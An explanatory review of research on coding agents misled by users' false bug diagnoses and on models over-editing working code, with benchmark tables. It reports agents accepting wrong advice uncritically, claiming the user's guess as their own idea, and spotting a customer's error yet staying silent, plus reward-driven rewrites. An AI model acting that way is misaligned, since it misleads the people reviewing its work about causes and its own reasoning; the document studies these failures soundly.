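Many bug reports already contain the user's guess about the bug, and adding a conflicting one would make the results hard to interpret. The researchers therefore had Gemini 3.1 Pro split each SWE-bench Verified report into two parts. The first held the facts, such as the expected behaviour, error messages and code that reproduces the failure. The second held the user's own diagnosis, suggested fix or pointers to code, and was empty in 202 of the 500 reports. In the main experiment, they replaced the second part with the false suggestion.

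This procedure changes two things at once, because the agent gains a false suggestion and loses whatever help the original guess provided. Two further conditions show that the loss of the original guess matters little:

| What the agent received | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | 77.2% | 78.0% |
| Facts and the user's own guess, split and put back together | 76.6% | 77.2% |
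| Original report plus false suggestion | 68.8% | 72.4% |
| Facts plus false suggestion | 68.8% | 70.8% |

Splitting the report and reassembling it lowered scores by less than one percentage point. Leaving the user's own guess in place alongside the false suggestion did not change Gemini 3.1 Pro's score and raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's by only 1.6 points. The false suggestion therefore causes almost all of the drop in scores.

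### How much the agents lose

The researchers report each loss relative to the model's original score:

```
relative drop = (score with suggestion − original score) / original score
```

GPT 5.5 originally resolved 80.5% of its SWE-bench Verified tasks and resolved 64.0% with the false suggestions. The difference is −16.5 percentage points, and −16.5 / 80.5 gives a relative drop of 20.5%. The results for the three programming benchmarks were:

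| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.2 → 68.8 (−10.9%) | 53.8 → 37.2 (−30.8%) | 67.4 → 36.0 (−46.7%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.0 → 70.8 (−9.2%) | 53.8 → 42.8 (−20.3%) | 68.5 → 44.9 (−34.4%) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.8 → 71.4 (−10.5%) | 61.5 → 63.0 (+2.4%) | 67.4 → 53.9 (−20.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0 → 75.5 (−16.1%) | 71.0 → 59.5 (−16.2%) | 67.9 → 61.7 (−9.1%) |
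| GPT 5.5 | 80.5 → 64.0 (−20.5%) | 57.5 → 48.0 (−16.5%) | 76.5 → 58.0 (−24.2%) |

The largest drop was on Terminal-Bench, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 32 of the 89 tasks instead of 60. Opus 4.8 had the highest original score on SWE-bench Verified but still lost 14.5 points, more than any of the Gemini models.

The table is less reliable for comparing models. On Terminal-Bench, each Gemini model received false suggestions it had generated itself, while Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 received suggestions from Gemini 3.5 Flash. A model may be especially likely to accept its own false suggestions. Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 also attempted only 200 tasks from each SWE-bench collection.

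Gemini 3.7 Flash on SWE-bench Pro was the only one of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark that improved with the suggestions, solving 126 of 200 tasks instead of 123. It solved 11 tasks that it had failed before and failed eight that it had solved. The researchers think the suggestions prompted the model to explore without doing harm. But a difference this small could easily be chance, so the result is better read as no measurable effect.

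Wu and colleagues also calculated the drop for only the tasks a model had originally solved, and describe this as isolating the effect of the bad advice. By that measure, GPT 5.5 lost 46 of its 161 solved tasks on SWE-bench Verified (28.6%). But it also solved 13 tasks that it had failed without the suggestion. As in Haroon and colleagues' retests, the model would have failed some of the 46 on a second run even without the suggestion. The drop over all tasks doesn't have this problem, because lucky and unlucky runs roughly cancel out.

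In another experiment, the researchers ordered the agents to follow the user's suggestions exactly. Gemini 3.1 Pro still resolved 50.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 60.6%. The researchers attribute these results to the agents using tests to correct themselves. Some suggestions may also have been harmless, because the generator was instructed to make its best attempt if it couldn't find advice that would break the tests.

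These scores roughly show how far the agents followed the advice without being ordered to. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell 27.0 points when it was ordered to obey and 8.4 points, about 31% as much, when the advice was only a suggestion. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the proportion was 41%. Both models apparently resisted or recovered from most of the advice that could have lowered their scores.

### What the agents do with the suggestion

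A language model then read the agents' trajectories and marked the steps where an agent disagreed with the user or accepted the false suggestion. Disagreement was concentrated in successful runs and acceptance in failed ones. The design nearly guarantees this, since the generator chose advice that would make the tests fail if followed. The timing is more informative. In failed runs on SWE-bench Verified, the Gemini models usually accepted the suggestion early. In successful runs, they either noticed the flaw at once or gradually came to disagree as their tools returned evidence against it.

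Agents rarely weighed the suggestion before accepting it. The researchers sorted the cases of acceptance by type, and the largest group for every model was simple lack of reasoning, in which the agent treated the suggestion as fact. This group made up 53.5% of the cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 66.7% for Opus 4.8 and 89.3% for GPT 5.5. In one case, the agent wrote that the description "correctly points out" the source of the problem.

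Agents deferred openly less often. They appealed to the user's authority in 2.1% to 9.8% of cases; one wrote, "I MUST obey the user." Opus 4.8 voiced doubts but complied anyway in 19.0% of its cases, the highest share of any model. One agent that complied despite its doubts wrote that it had to follow the instruction, even though it thought this might create a new bug.

Most of these cases therefore look more like anchoring than a deliberate choice to please the user, though the evidence is limited. An agent may not write down why it accepted the user's claim, and training that rewards agreement could also lead it to accept claims without examining them.

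Agents sometimes also present the user's idea as their own. In an xarray task, the false suggestion was to change a method called `stack`, and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote, "My gut feeling is that the issue lies within the stack method itself." To measure how often this happens, Wu and colleagues extracted statements in which an agent claimed an idea as its own and checked whether the idea matched the false suggestion. They did the same for runs without the suggestion, because an agent may come up with a plausible wrong idea independently. The rate more than doubled when the suggestion was in the prompt.

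This makes a trajectory harder to review. Someone who reads that the agent suspected `stack` from the start may take this as independent support for the user's guess, when the agent is only repeating it. Repeating the guess doesn't always lead to a wrong patch, however. In the Django task about usernames, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote that it had "initially" thought the problem was in the login forms, which suggests that it later revised that diagnosis.

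An agent may also recognize that the user is wrong and not say so. In the customer-service benchmark, the Gemini models' reasoning identified the problem with the simulated customer's request in about 92% of conversations, but in 23.0% to 33.8% of those, the models never told the customer. Similarly, a debugging agent could patch `parse_doses` correctly without mentioning that `mean_dose` was fine, and the programmer would still think the bug had been in `mean_dose`.

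### Do warnings help?

The simplest defence is to tell the agent that users can be wrong. The researchers tested a general warning, which explained the XY problem and told the agent to evaluate every suggestion critically. They compared it with a specific warning that quoted the false suggestion and told the agent to ignore it.

| Benchmark and model | Original | False suggestion | With general warning | With specific warning |
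|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.2% | 68.8% | 68.6% | 78.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.0% | 70.8% | 72.8% | 77.4% |
| Terminal-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.4% | 36.0% | 55.1% | 65.2% |
| Terminal-Bench, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 68.5% | 44.9% | 57.3% | 66.3% |
| Terminal-Bench, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 67.4% | 53.9% | 68.5% | 70.6% |

The general warning recovered much of the loss on Terminal-Bench but almost none of it on SWE-bench Verified. Wu and colleagues also list SWE-bench Verified scores for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which barely improved with either warning. But they state elsewhere in the paper that they didn't test that model's defences on this benchmark, so it's unclear what those scores represent.

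The specific warning restored nearly all the original performance, which confirms that the suggestions caused the drops. The warning isn't a practical defence, because anyone who could write it would already know the guess was wrong.

The two benchmarks may differ because they present the false suggestion differently. A Terminal-Bench task is a complete instruction with the false suggestion added at the end, in at most two sentences. A warned agent can easily tell which part to doubt. On SWE-bench Verified, the suggestion can be any length and often explains the cause in full. To reject it, the agent has to work out the cause itself, and a warning doesn't make that easier. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

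In *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering*, Sovrano, Dominici and Bacchelli (2026) also found that warnings had limited success. They used PROBE-SWE, a benchmark of software-engineering decisions with two options each. Every decision comes in two versions that differ only in a biasing phrase. One version might add that keeping passwords in plain text is so much easier to manage, "right?" A logic program confirms that the correct choice is the same in both versions, so a model that changes its answer has reacted to the wording.

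In earlier work with PROBE-SWE, models changed their answers in 5.9% of pairs with an anchoring phrase and in 35.3% of pairs that revealed how a similar decision had turned out. Sovrano and colleagues then tried several instructions on six small or inexpensive models and averaged the results over eight kinds of bias:

| Instruction | Share of answers that changed |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| Reason step by step | 16.1% |
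| Don't let any cognitive bias influence you | 10.3% |
| The same, plus "You are an unbiased software engineer" | 8.3% |
| State the relevant best practices and use them to decide, plus the bias warning | about 6.3% |

The warnings lowered the average, but the improvement was not statistically significant for any single kind of bias. Stating the relevant principles worked better, roughly halving the average. The principles give the model something to check the options against, whereas a warning only tells it to be careful. The decisions in PROBE-SWE concern matters such as designs and priorities, not the location of a bug, and the models were much weaker than those in *XYEval*, so the result may not carry over to a coding agent.

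### Earlier tests with injected misdiagnoses

A year before *XYEval*, *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied the same problem as one of several situations in which agents act on false information. It started from a real bug report about `f1_score`, a function that measures how well a classifier performs. Users can choose which categories the function averages over. The reporter noticed wrong averages whenever the selection included category 0, and described that as the condition for the bug. In fact, the function ignored the selection and always averaged over every category. The agent followed the report and added a special case that begins `if 0 in labels`.

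The reporter described a pattern they had really seen, but the fault was broader than that pattern. This kind of false suggestion is hard to reject because the evidence in the report appears to support it.

To create more cases, the researchers took SWE-bench Verified tasks that at least three of five models had solved. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a short misdiagnosis for each task, using the correct patch to avoid the true cause. An agent based on GPT-4.1 then worked on the task until o4-mini judged the agent had seen enough to act. The researchers froze the trajectory there and asked other models for the next step. They counted a model as misled if it accepted the misdiagnosis and acted on it.

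| Model | Misled |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.4% |
| GPT-4o | 34.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.6% |

These percentages aren't comparable with the drops in *XYEval*. A model that took a wrong step in *MIRAGE-Bench* had no chance to run a test and recover, and the researchers never checked a final patch. The models also started from a search that GPT-4.1 had carried out with the misdiagnosis in its prompt. The models tested are all from 2024 or early 2025.

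The scores also depend on o4-mini's judgment of each step, which matched human labels in about 76% of a sample from the whole benchmark. One published example of a misled agent is doubtful. The bug was that Django's `HttpResponse` didn't handle memoryview objects, a Python type for raw data. The agent changed the `make_bytes` method to convert them, an edit that Zhang and colleagues describe as redundant and incorrect. But Django now converts these objects in that same method, so the agent may have been largely right.

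Models that can't run code may be even easier to sway. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) asked models whether code contained specific signs of poor design. Misleading cues from the user reversed up to 72% of their decisions about the same code. Design flaws are partly a matter of taste, so a model has more room to agree with the user than it does when a test fails. Shahriar and colleagues found that wording and context also influenced all eight models they tested when the models judged whether code was vulnerable.

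### How often are users wrong?

How much these effects matter in practice depends on how often users mislead a model. Sovrano and colleagues searched for biasing phrases in DevGPT, a collection of 35,784 prompts from developers' conversations with ChatGPT. A classifier picked out suspicious prompts, and a language model narrowed these to 5,269 about coding. A further search and a manual review left 97 prompts with an explicit biasing phrase, or 1.84% of the 5,269. Thirty contained a request for confirmation, such as "Am I right?", and only six contained an anchoring phrase, such as a request to return to an earlier version.

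The count of 97 is a lower bound, because nobody checked the prompts that the classifier hadn't flagged. The researchers also call the 1.84% a lower bound, but it is a share of the 5,269 prompts that the classifier had flagged as suspicious, so the share among all coding prompts could be lower. A safer minimum is 97 out of all 35,784 prompts, or 0.27%.

A wrong guess doesn't have to include a biasing phrase, however. "The bug is in `mean_dose`" contains no popularity claim, leading question or boast of certainty, but it could still send a model to the wrong function. Guesses of some kind are common in bug reports. Of the 500 reports in SWE-bench Verified, 298 contained a diagnosis, a suggested fix or a pointer to code. Those reports come from users of large open-source projects, who may guess more often and more accurately than someone pasting code into a chat. Neither study shows what share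 of the guesses was wrong.

Without knowing what share of real tasks come with a wrong guess, nobody can turn the drops in *XYEval* into an estimate of everyday losses. If one task in ten came with a wrong guess as harmful as those in the experiment, a 20.5% loss on those tasks would reduce the overall score by about 2%. Real wrong guesses may also be more or less misleading than the experiment's. The generator had the answer and searched for advice that would fail, whereas users don't try to mislead and often hedge. But a user's mistake often comes from the same misleading error message that the model receives, and the two may then reinforce each other.

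### Is it reasonable to trust the user?

One could argue that agents are right to follow users, who know their own software and often point to the right place. The BenchChecker study found that some bug reports even hint at the solution. An agent that ignored such hints would waste work and annoy people. *XYEval* tests agents only with false advice, so it measures the harm of trusting users but not the benefit.

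The researchers could have measured that benefit by giving agents the facts of each report with and without the user's guess, but they don't report results without it. The closest evidence comes from the lists of suspicious locations that Shi and colleagues gave to agents. When the first location on a list was correct, the change in success rate ranged from −2.6 to +1.7 percentage points across the 18 combinations of tool and model, with an unweighted average of about −0.3. When the list contained no correct location, the change ranged from −12.3 to +1.5 points and averaged about −4.5.

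The worst of these cases shows how the costs can outweigh the benefits. A tool called OrcaLoca advised GPT-5.6 Luna on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified:

| OrcaLoca's list | Tasks | Solved without it | Solved with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct location first | 351 | 278 | 281 |
| Correct location further down | 43 | 25 | 24 |
| No correct location | 106 | 64 | 51 |

The first suggestion was right for 70% of the tasks, but the agent solved 11 fewer tasks overall. If a correct first suggestion adds 0.9 points and a useless list subtracts 12.3, the tool would have to be right about 93% of the time to break even. The figures come from single runs, so the exact threshold is unreliable.

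Correct locations helped so little mainly because the agents didn't need them. In 88.6% to 99.4% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark, agents without hints reached a file that the reference patch changes. A correct hint got them there sooner and could reduce the text they processed during repair by up to 39.2%. A wrong hint gave them a reason to look in the wrong place first. GPT-5.6 Luna anchored on misleading suggestions from the tool OrcaLoca in 39 of 40 cases and recovered in 29 of them. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite anchored on misleading suggestions from another tool, LocAgent, in 33 of 40 cases and recovered in only 14.

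Other studies found larger benefits from good hints. *IssueExec* (2026) supplied better locations to Agentless, the fixed repair pipeline, and raised its resolve rate from 32.00% to 37.67%. Agentless can't search again after a wrong start, so it depends more on the first location than an agent does. *SHERLOC* gave agents a diagnosis along with the locations, and the resolve rate rose or stayed the same in eight of ten settings. Shi and colleagues report that a correct description of the cause can help agents more than a correct location alone, and that locations are more useful when the bug report contains few clues.

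A knowledgeable user can supply this kind of information, so their hints may be more useful than a tool's list. None of these studies used hints from real users, and a model may give a person's opinion more weight than a tool's output.

Many users' hints are highly accurate, which is a good reason for an agent to look first where the user points, but not to edit the code there before checking. In the dose program, the agent can check by printing the list that `parse_doses` returns for "2.5;3.5". The list is empty although the input contains two numbers, so something has gone wrong before `mean_dose` divides. This check takes one command and would be just as useful if the user had been right.

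## Why do models rewrite working code when one line is wrong?

Models trained with a reward for passing tests and no penalty for large edits fix more bugs but also rewrite more working code. This is the best-tested explanation, although the experiments used small models. Asking a model to keep the original code removes about a third of the unnecessary changes. Coding agents in real repositories over-edit less than the size of their patches suggests, because most of their extra lines are tests and documentation.

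### Rewriting around the fault, over it or past it

A model that changes more code than necessary may still fix the bug. It may also solve the whole task again without finding the bug, or tidy the code and leave the bug in place.

The strongest evidence is for needless changes around a correct repair. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a short Python function whose only bug was an off-by-one boundary. A one-line change makes the function pass all five of its tests. GPT-5.4's version also passed all five, but it deleted five lines and added 60 to check the input, convert data types, handle missing values and resample a curve.

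A model that solves the task again from its description replaces the old code, which removes the bug whether or not the model noticed it. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) shows GPT-5.2 completely rewriting a faulty binary search program in this way. Complete rewrites are well documented, but the evidence that models miss the bug is indirect, because a model could also find the bug and then rewrite the whole program.

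A rewrite can also reintroduce the bug. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that should round halves away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15 and −14.5 becomes −15. The faulty version rounded both towards zero, and correcting two lines would have fixed it. One model replaced the whole body of the function. Its version rounds 14.5 correctly but still turns −14.5 into −14.

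Tidying that leaves the fault in place is easy to illustrate with the dose program. A model might shorten `parse_doses` to this:

```
def parse_doses(text):
    return [float(field) for field in text.split(";") if field.isdigit()]
```

The function is now neater, but it still discards "2.5". There is little evidence on how often this happens. *OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, lists patches that change only comments or have no effect among its failure types. In a sample of failed patches that contained some correct edits, *Precise Debugging Benchmark* found that 29.4% missed at least one bug and also made unnecessary or harmful changes. Some of those changes were probably failed repairs rather than tidying.

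*LintEval* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models tidy programs that already work. Models had to clear the warnings of a linter, a tool that flags poor style and risky code, without changing what the program did. Only 67.1% of the files still passed their tests after GPT-5.2's edits, compared with 76.3% after edits by standard automatic fixing tools. The experiment shows that tidying can break working code, but it didn't measure how often a bug survives tidying.

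### Edit precision and bug recall

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* plants known bugs in working programs and scores a model's edits with two measures:

```
edit precision = (1 / |Ê|) × Σ F(i) × |E_i|
bug recall     = (1 / k)  × Σ F(i)
```

Here Ê is the set of lines the model edited, k is the number of planted bugs, and E_i is the set of lines in the known fix for bug i. Both sums run over all the bugs. To find F(i), the benchmark applies the model's edit for bug i and the known fixes for the other bugs. F(i) is 1 if the resulting program passes every test and 0 otherwise.

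Suppose a program has one bug on one line, and a model edits ten lines, including the buggy one. Then k = 1, |E_1| = 1, |Ê| = 10 and F(1) = 1. Bug recall is 1 / 1 = 1, and edit precision is (1 × 1) / 10 = 0.1.

A good repair may need slightly more lines than the known fix, so the benchmark allows a tolerance, which is two lines for single-line bugs. It looks for the smallest part of the model's edit that still fixes the bug and gives credit for those lines, up to the length of the known fix plus the tolerance. For a one-line bug, the scores work out as follows:

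| The model's edit | Recall | Precision without tolerance | Precision with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line, correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three lines, all needed | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Five lines, all needed | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Ten lines, one needed | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ten lines, fault remains | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The main test set, PDB-Single, has 5,751 Python programs with one to four single-line bugs each. The prompt told models to fix only the bugs, make minimal edits and not write a new solution. These are the results for five of the nine models:

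| Model | Edit precision | Bug recall | Programs that pass all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.8% | 81.4% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4% | 83.5% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 65.8% | 77.2% | 70.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 45.0% | 71.2% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 39.7% | 71.7% | 76.1% |

GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 look equally good on tests alone, but their edit precision differs by 32 percentage points. All the scores are somewhat low because the researchers removed 1,838 programs that at least seven of the nine models handled perfectly. Precision rises to 50.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex and 78.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when those programs are included.

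Average recall below the pass rate is another sign of rewriting. A program that passes every test should have no planted bugs left, so average recall should be at least as high as the pass rate. For GPT-5.1-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, it is lower. This can happen when a model restructures a program so heavily that the benchmark can't match its edits to the bugs. The researchers inspected passing patches with imperfect recall and found that 70% were correct but couldn't be matched for this reason.

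Some patches passed the tests and fixed every bug but changed too much. In 66.8% of those inspected, the model had modified correct code, for example by renaming variables or reordering statements. Another 13.7% contained a correct but longer fix, 9.8% added redundant checks, and 7.8% were complete rewrites. The remaining 1.9% fixed real bugs that the reference solution had missed.

Unnecessary edits can also make a model fail the task. Of the failed patches with some correct edits, 39.2% fixed every planted bug but broke something else.

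On 500 of the programs, models got up to three attempts and saw the tests and error messages. They passed the tests more often and fixed more bugs, but the precision of their edits mostly stayed the same or fell. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had the highest precision in this setting, at about 50%.

Newer models do better. PDB-Wild has 484 programs with bugs that span several lines, and 228 of them use files from real repositories. Its tolerance is one line.

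| Developer | Older model: precision / pass rate | Newer model: precision / pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 68.7% / 69.2% | Claude Opus 4.7: 77.8% / 75.8% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 58.3% / 68.8% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 77.8% / 85.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1-Codex: 37.1% / 68.6% | GPT-5.5: 60.9% / 84.3% |

Precision rose for all three developers, by 9 to 24 points, though the researchers stress that the gap between models persists, and GPT-5.5 is still 17 points behind the other two newer models. The Anthropic comparison is the least informative, because Opus is a larger class of model than Sonnet.

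### What the extra code does

Zhu and colleagues, at the National University of Singapore, measured over-editing in tokens instead of lines. They planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 Python functions, which averaged about ten lines of code. Half of the bugs needed a change to only one token. Their measure is the excess edit distance:

```
excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C)
```

C is the faulty code, G is the known fix and M is the model's version. The distance d between two versions is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one into the other, divided by the number of tokens in the longer version. If a function has 100 tokens and one is wrong, d(G, C) is 0.01. A model that replaces 20 of the tokens has a d(M, C) of 0.20, so its excess over the known fix is 0.19. This is close to the average of 0.195 across the 50 model settings tested.

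Five models tried to repair an expanded set of 2,000 faulty programs, and 530 of their passing repairs had an excess of at least 0.5. The researchers had GPT-5.5 label these largest edits to see what the extra code was for. One repair could have several labels.

| Pattern | Share of the largest edits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive checks | 64.2% | Validates input or adds a fallback |
| Rewritten data flow | 63.2% | Replaces a simple count with new dictionaries and loops |
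| Changed outputs or side effects | 34.7% | Writes one JSON list where the original wrote one record per line |
| Added features | 23.6% | Adds a legend and grid to a plot |
| Backup resources | 3.2% | Hardcodes a word list in case a download fails |

These shares are for extreme cases. The 530 repairs are only 6.5% of the 8,195 passing repairs the five models produced, and GPT-5.5 wrote 213 of the 530. In about a third of all passing repairs, the model changed no more than the known fix did.

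The models that edited least also tended to repair the most functions. With the plain request and no extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 91.8% of the tasks with an excess of 0.070, while GPT-5.4 passed 77.0% with an excess of 0.327. Models therefore don't have to over-edit to fix more bugs.

### Coding agents in real repositories

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* that agents' patches are consistently longer than the reference patches in SWE-bench Verified. But length alone doesn't show whether the extra lines are unnecessary.

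Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined 7,660 successful patches from 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. They divided each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, removed one block at a time and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unnecessary. They did the same with the developers' own patches.

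On SWE-bench Verified, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, but only 0.86 times as many when tests and documentation were excluded. Tests made up 61% of the extra edits, code 21%, and documentation 13%. On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% in a developer's. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than the developers, and three Gemini Flash models left significantly more.

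The results were similar on DeepSWE, a set of larger tasks that mostly involve building features. About a fifth of the agents' code blocks were unneeded, and about the same share of the developers'. Most of the agents' extra edits were code.

The comparison depends on how "needed" is defined. The researchers tried a second rule, which counts a block as needed if removing it undoes a change in behaviour that the developers' patch also makes. Under this rule, agents left 4.5 percentage points more unneeded code than developers. But the rule favours the developers, because their blocks are compared with their own patch.

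Measuring edits by block also misses some over-editing. If a ten-line block contains one line that the fix needs, removing the block makes the tests fail, so all ten lines count as needed. Counted by line, the same edit has an edit precision of only 0.1. An agent can therefore leave few unneeded blocks and still rewrite too much around the fault, so the good results for agents don't contradict the poor ones from *Precise Debugging Benchmark*.

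Goel and colleagues ran most of the unneeded blocks on further inputs and found that 89% changed the program's behaviour, for instance by raising or hiding an error.

### Which causes have researchers tested?

Ke and colleagues tested the effect of rewarding correctness alone. They trained small Qwen2.5-Coder models with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. One version got the same reward for any correct repair. Another got slightly less if a correct repair changed a lot of code. The table gives results for the seven-billion-parameter model on Python and on Verilog, a language for describing hardware. A "small" repair changes no more lines than the known fix.

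| Training | Python: correct | Python: correct and small | Verilog: correct | Verilog: correct and small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Reward for correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Reward for correctness and small edits | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

With the correctness-only reward, the model fixed more bugs, but far fewer of its repairs were small. During training, its edits grew to more than 60% of the length of the original program. The two versions were trained on the same data for the same number of steps, so the difference between them comes from the reward.

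Zhu and colleagues found the same effect with a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Training for correctness alone gave an average excess of 0.189, while adding a penalty for large edits gave 0.050 and a slightly higher pass rate. These experiments show that a correctness-only reward can cause over-editing, but it may not be why large commercial models over-edit, since they may have had other kinds of training too.

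Another possible cause is that models read "fix this" as a request for robust code. Zhu and colleagues suggested this and tested it by adding an instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible. Average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, so how models read the request does matter, but two-thirds of the excess remained. Both prompts asked the model to "fix and complete" the function, and the word "complete" may have led it to add code.

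A model that is uncertain where the bug is might also change several parts of the code to raise the chance of fixing it. Nobody has tested this well. Zhu and colleagues found the largest edits for bugs in list slices, with an average excess of 0.353, although models repaired 87.4% of these bugs. They think such a bug can suggest that checks are missing elsewhere, but they didn't measure how uncertain the models were.

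*Adversarial Review* (2026) gives an example of doubt making a patch larger. In the task astropy-14182, an agent had to add an option to the code that writes tables. A second model, acting as reviewer, produced a question about what would happen if a user called `read()` separately. The agent then removed an existing variable and added a `read` method, and the patch failed the hidden tests. A plain agent had solved the task with a smaller patch. The paper calls the extra changes unnecessary, but Astropy's developers made similar ones in their own fix, so the patch may have failed because the agent wrote them badly.

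Agents write most of their unneeded code while writing the fix. Goel and colleagues traced 3,987 unneeded code blocks to the steps that wrote them and found that 83% came from steps that wrote the fix. Only 154 blocks were left over from steps in which the agent was exploring or reproducing the bug. Code that an agent wrote while revising a fix was also unneeded only slightly more often than code from its first fix (29% against 25%), so trying one guess after another seems to explain little of the over-editing.

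Memorized solutions don't seem to be the main cause either. A model might paste a published solution it recalls over the faulty program, but then its edits should be less precise on a reworded version it has never seen. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* tested this with 500 programs, and average precision rose by about three points.

More capable models don't always make smaller edits. Zhu and colleagues found that extended reasoning reduced the excess for some models and increased it for others. Within the Qwen2.5-Coder family, the average excess of passing repairs rose from 0.108 for the 14-billion-parameter model to 0.127 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

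The answer format may also contribute. In the tests on short programs, models had to return the complete program, so rewriting a line took no more effort than copying it. Ke and colleagues point out that in larger projects, models usually write only the changes. No experiment has compared the two formats directly, and Claude Code's precision of about 50% suggests that format is at most part of the explanation.

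### Asking for smaller edits

On short functions, a request to preserve the code works well and costs nothing. Zhu and colleagues saw the excess fall in all 50 model settings, and the pass rate rose in 40 of them. The models that over-edited most had the most to gain. The four models in the table used extended reasoning:

| Model | Excess: plain request → with clause | Pass rate: plain request → with clause |
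|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.395 → 0.226 | 72.3% → 81.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.299 → 0.159 | 82.3% → 83.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.145 → 0.077 | 85.8% → 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.075 → 0.059 | 91.2% → 93.0% |
| Average of all 50 settings | 0.195 → 0.131 | 81.5% → 83.7% |

Qwen3-14B was also tested with stricter wordings. A limit of three changed lines cut its excess from 0.123 to 0.024 with almost no effect on the pass rate. Telling the model to locate the bug before fixing it gave an excess of 0.050 and the highest pass rate of any wording, 81.3%, though pass rates differed little between wordings.

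*Precise Debugging Benchmark* also tested models without its usual instruction to make minimal edits. Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 percentage points, so it had been limiting its edits mostly because it was instructed to. GPT-5.1-Codex's precision fell below 20%.

Asking for minimal changes is less reliable in other settings. When Ke and colleagues asked GPT-4 for minimal changes to Verilog code, the share of repairs that were both correct and small rose from 2.3% to 22.1%, but the overall share of correct repairs fell from 69.5% to 56.0%. Goel and colleagues cite earlier work in which asking agents working in repositories for minimal patches barely helped.

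Unneeded code can also be removed after the agent has finished. Goel and colleagues asked agents to review their own patches. The agents found 35.5% of the unneeded code, and 65.7% of what they flagged really was unneeded. A program that removed any block the visible tests didn't require found 67.3% of the unneeded code, but more than half of what it removed was needed. Afterward, 89% of the patches still solved their task, so the program broke about one working patch in nine.

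### Training for smaller edits

Zhu and colleagues compared several ways of teaching Qwen3-4B to make small repairs. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to reproduce the known fixes. Preference training used pairs of the model's own working repairs and favoured the smaller one in each pair. Reinforcement learning rewarded working repairs and subtracted points for excess edits. They tested each version on the kinds of bug it had trained on, on 20 new kinds, and on LiveCodeBench, a test of general coding ability on which the original model scored 32.6%.

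| Training method | Pass rate, familiar bugs | Pass rate, new bugs | Excess, new bugs | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on known fixes | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Supervised, on the model's own smallest repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference training | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Supervised training on the known fixes mostly taught the model to undo the particular bugs it had seen. Its excess editing on new bugs was very low, but that figure covers only the 45.8% of programs it repaired. The gains from reinforcement learning carried over to new bugs, and the training didn't harm general coding ability. The gains also extended to real Java bugs from Defects4J, where average excess editing fell from 0.114 to 0.060. The pass rate on those bugs barely changed, but it was only about 7%.

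*QiMeng-PRepair* also uses reinforcement learning, but its reward doesn't require a known fix. The model first plants bugs in correct programs, then makes a group of attempts to repair each one. If enough attempts succeed, the successful ones lose a small part of their reward based on how much code they changed compared with the others. If too few succeed, there is no penalty, so the model first has to learn to fix the bug.

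The Verilog results may overstate how well this method works, because the training and test programs came from the same collection. But the researchers also trained models on either Python or Verilog and tested them on the other. With the size penalty, correctness held steady and more of the repairs were small. A model trained on Python for correctness alone got worse at Verilog, where the share of its repairs that were both correct and small fell from 36.4% to 10.9%.

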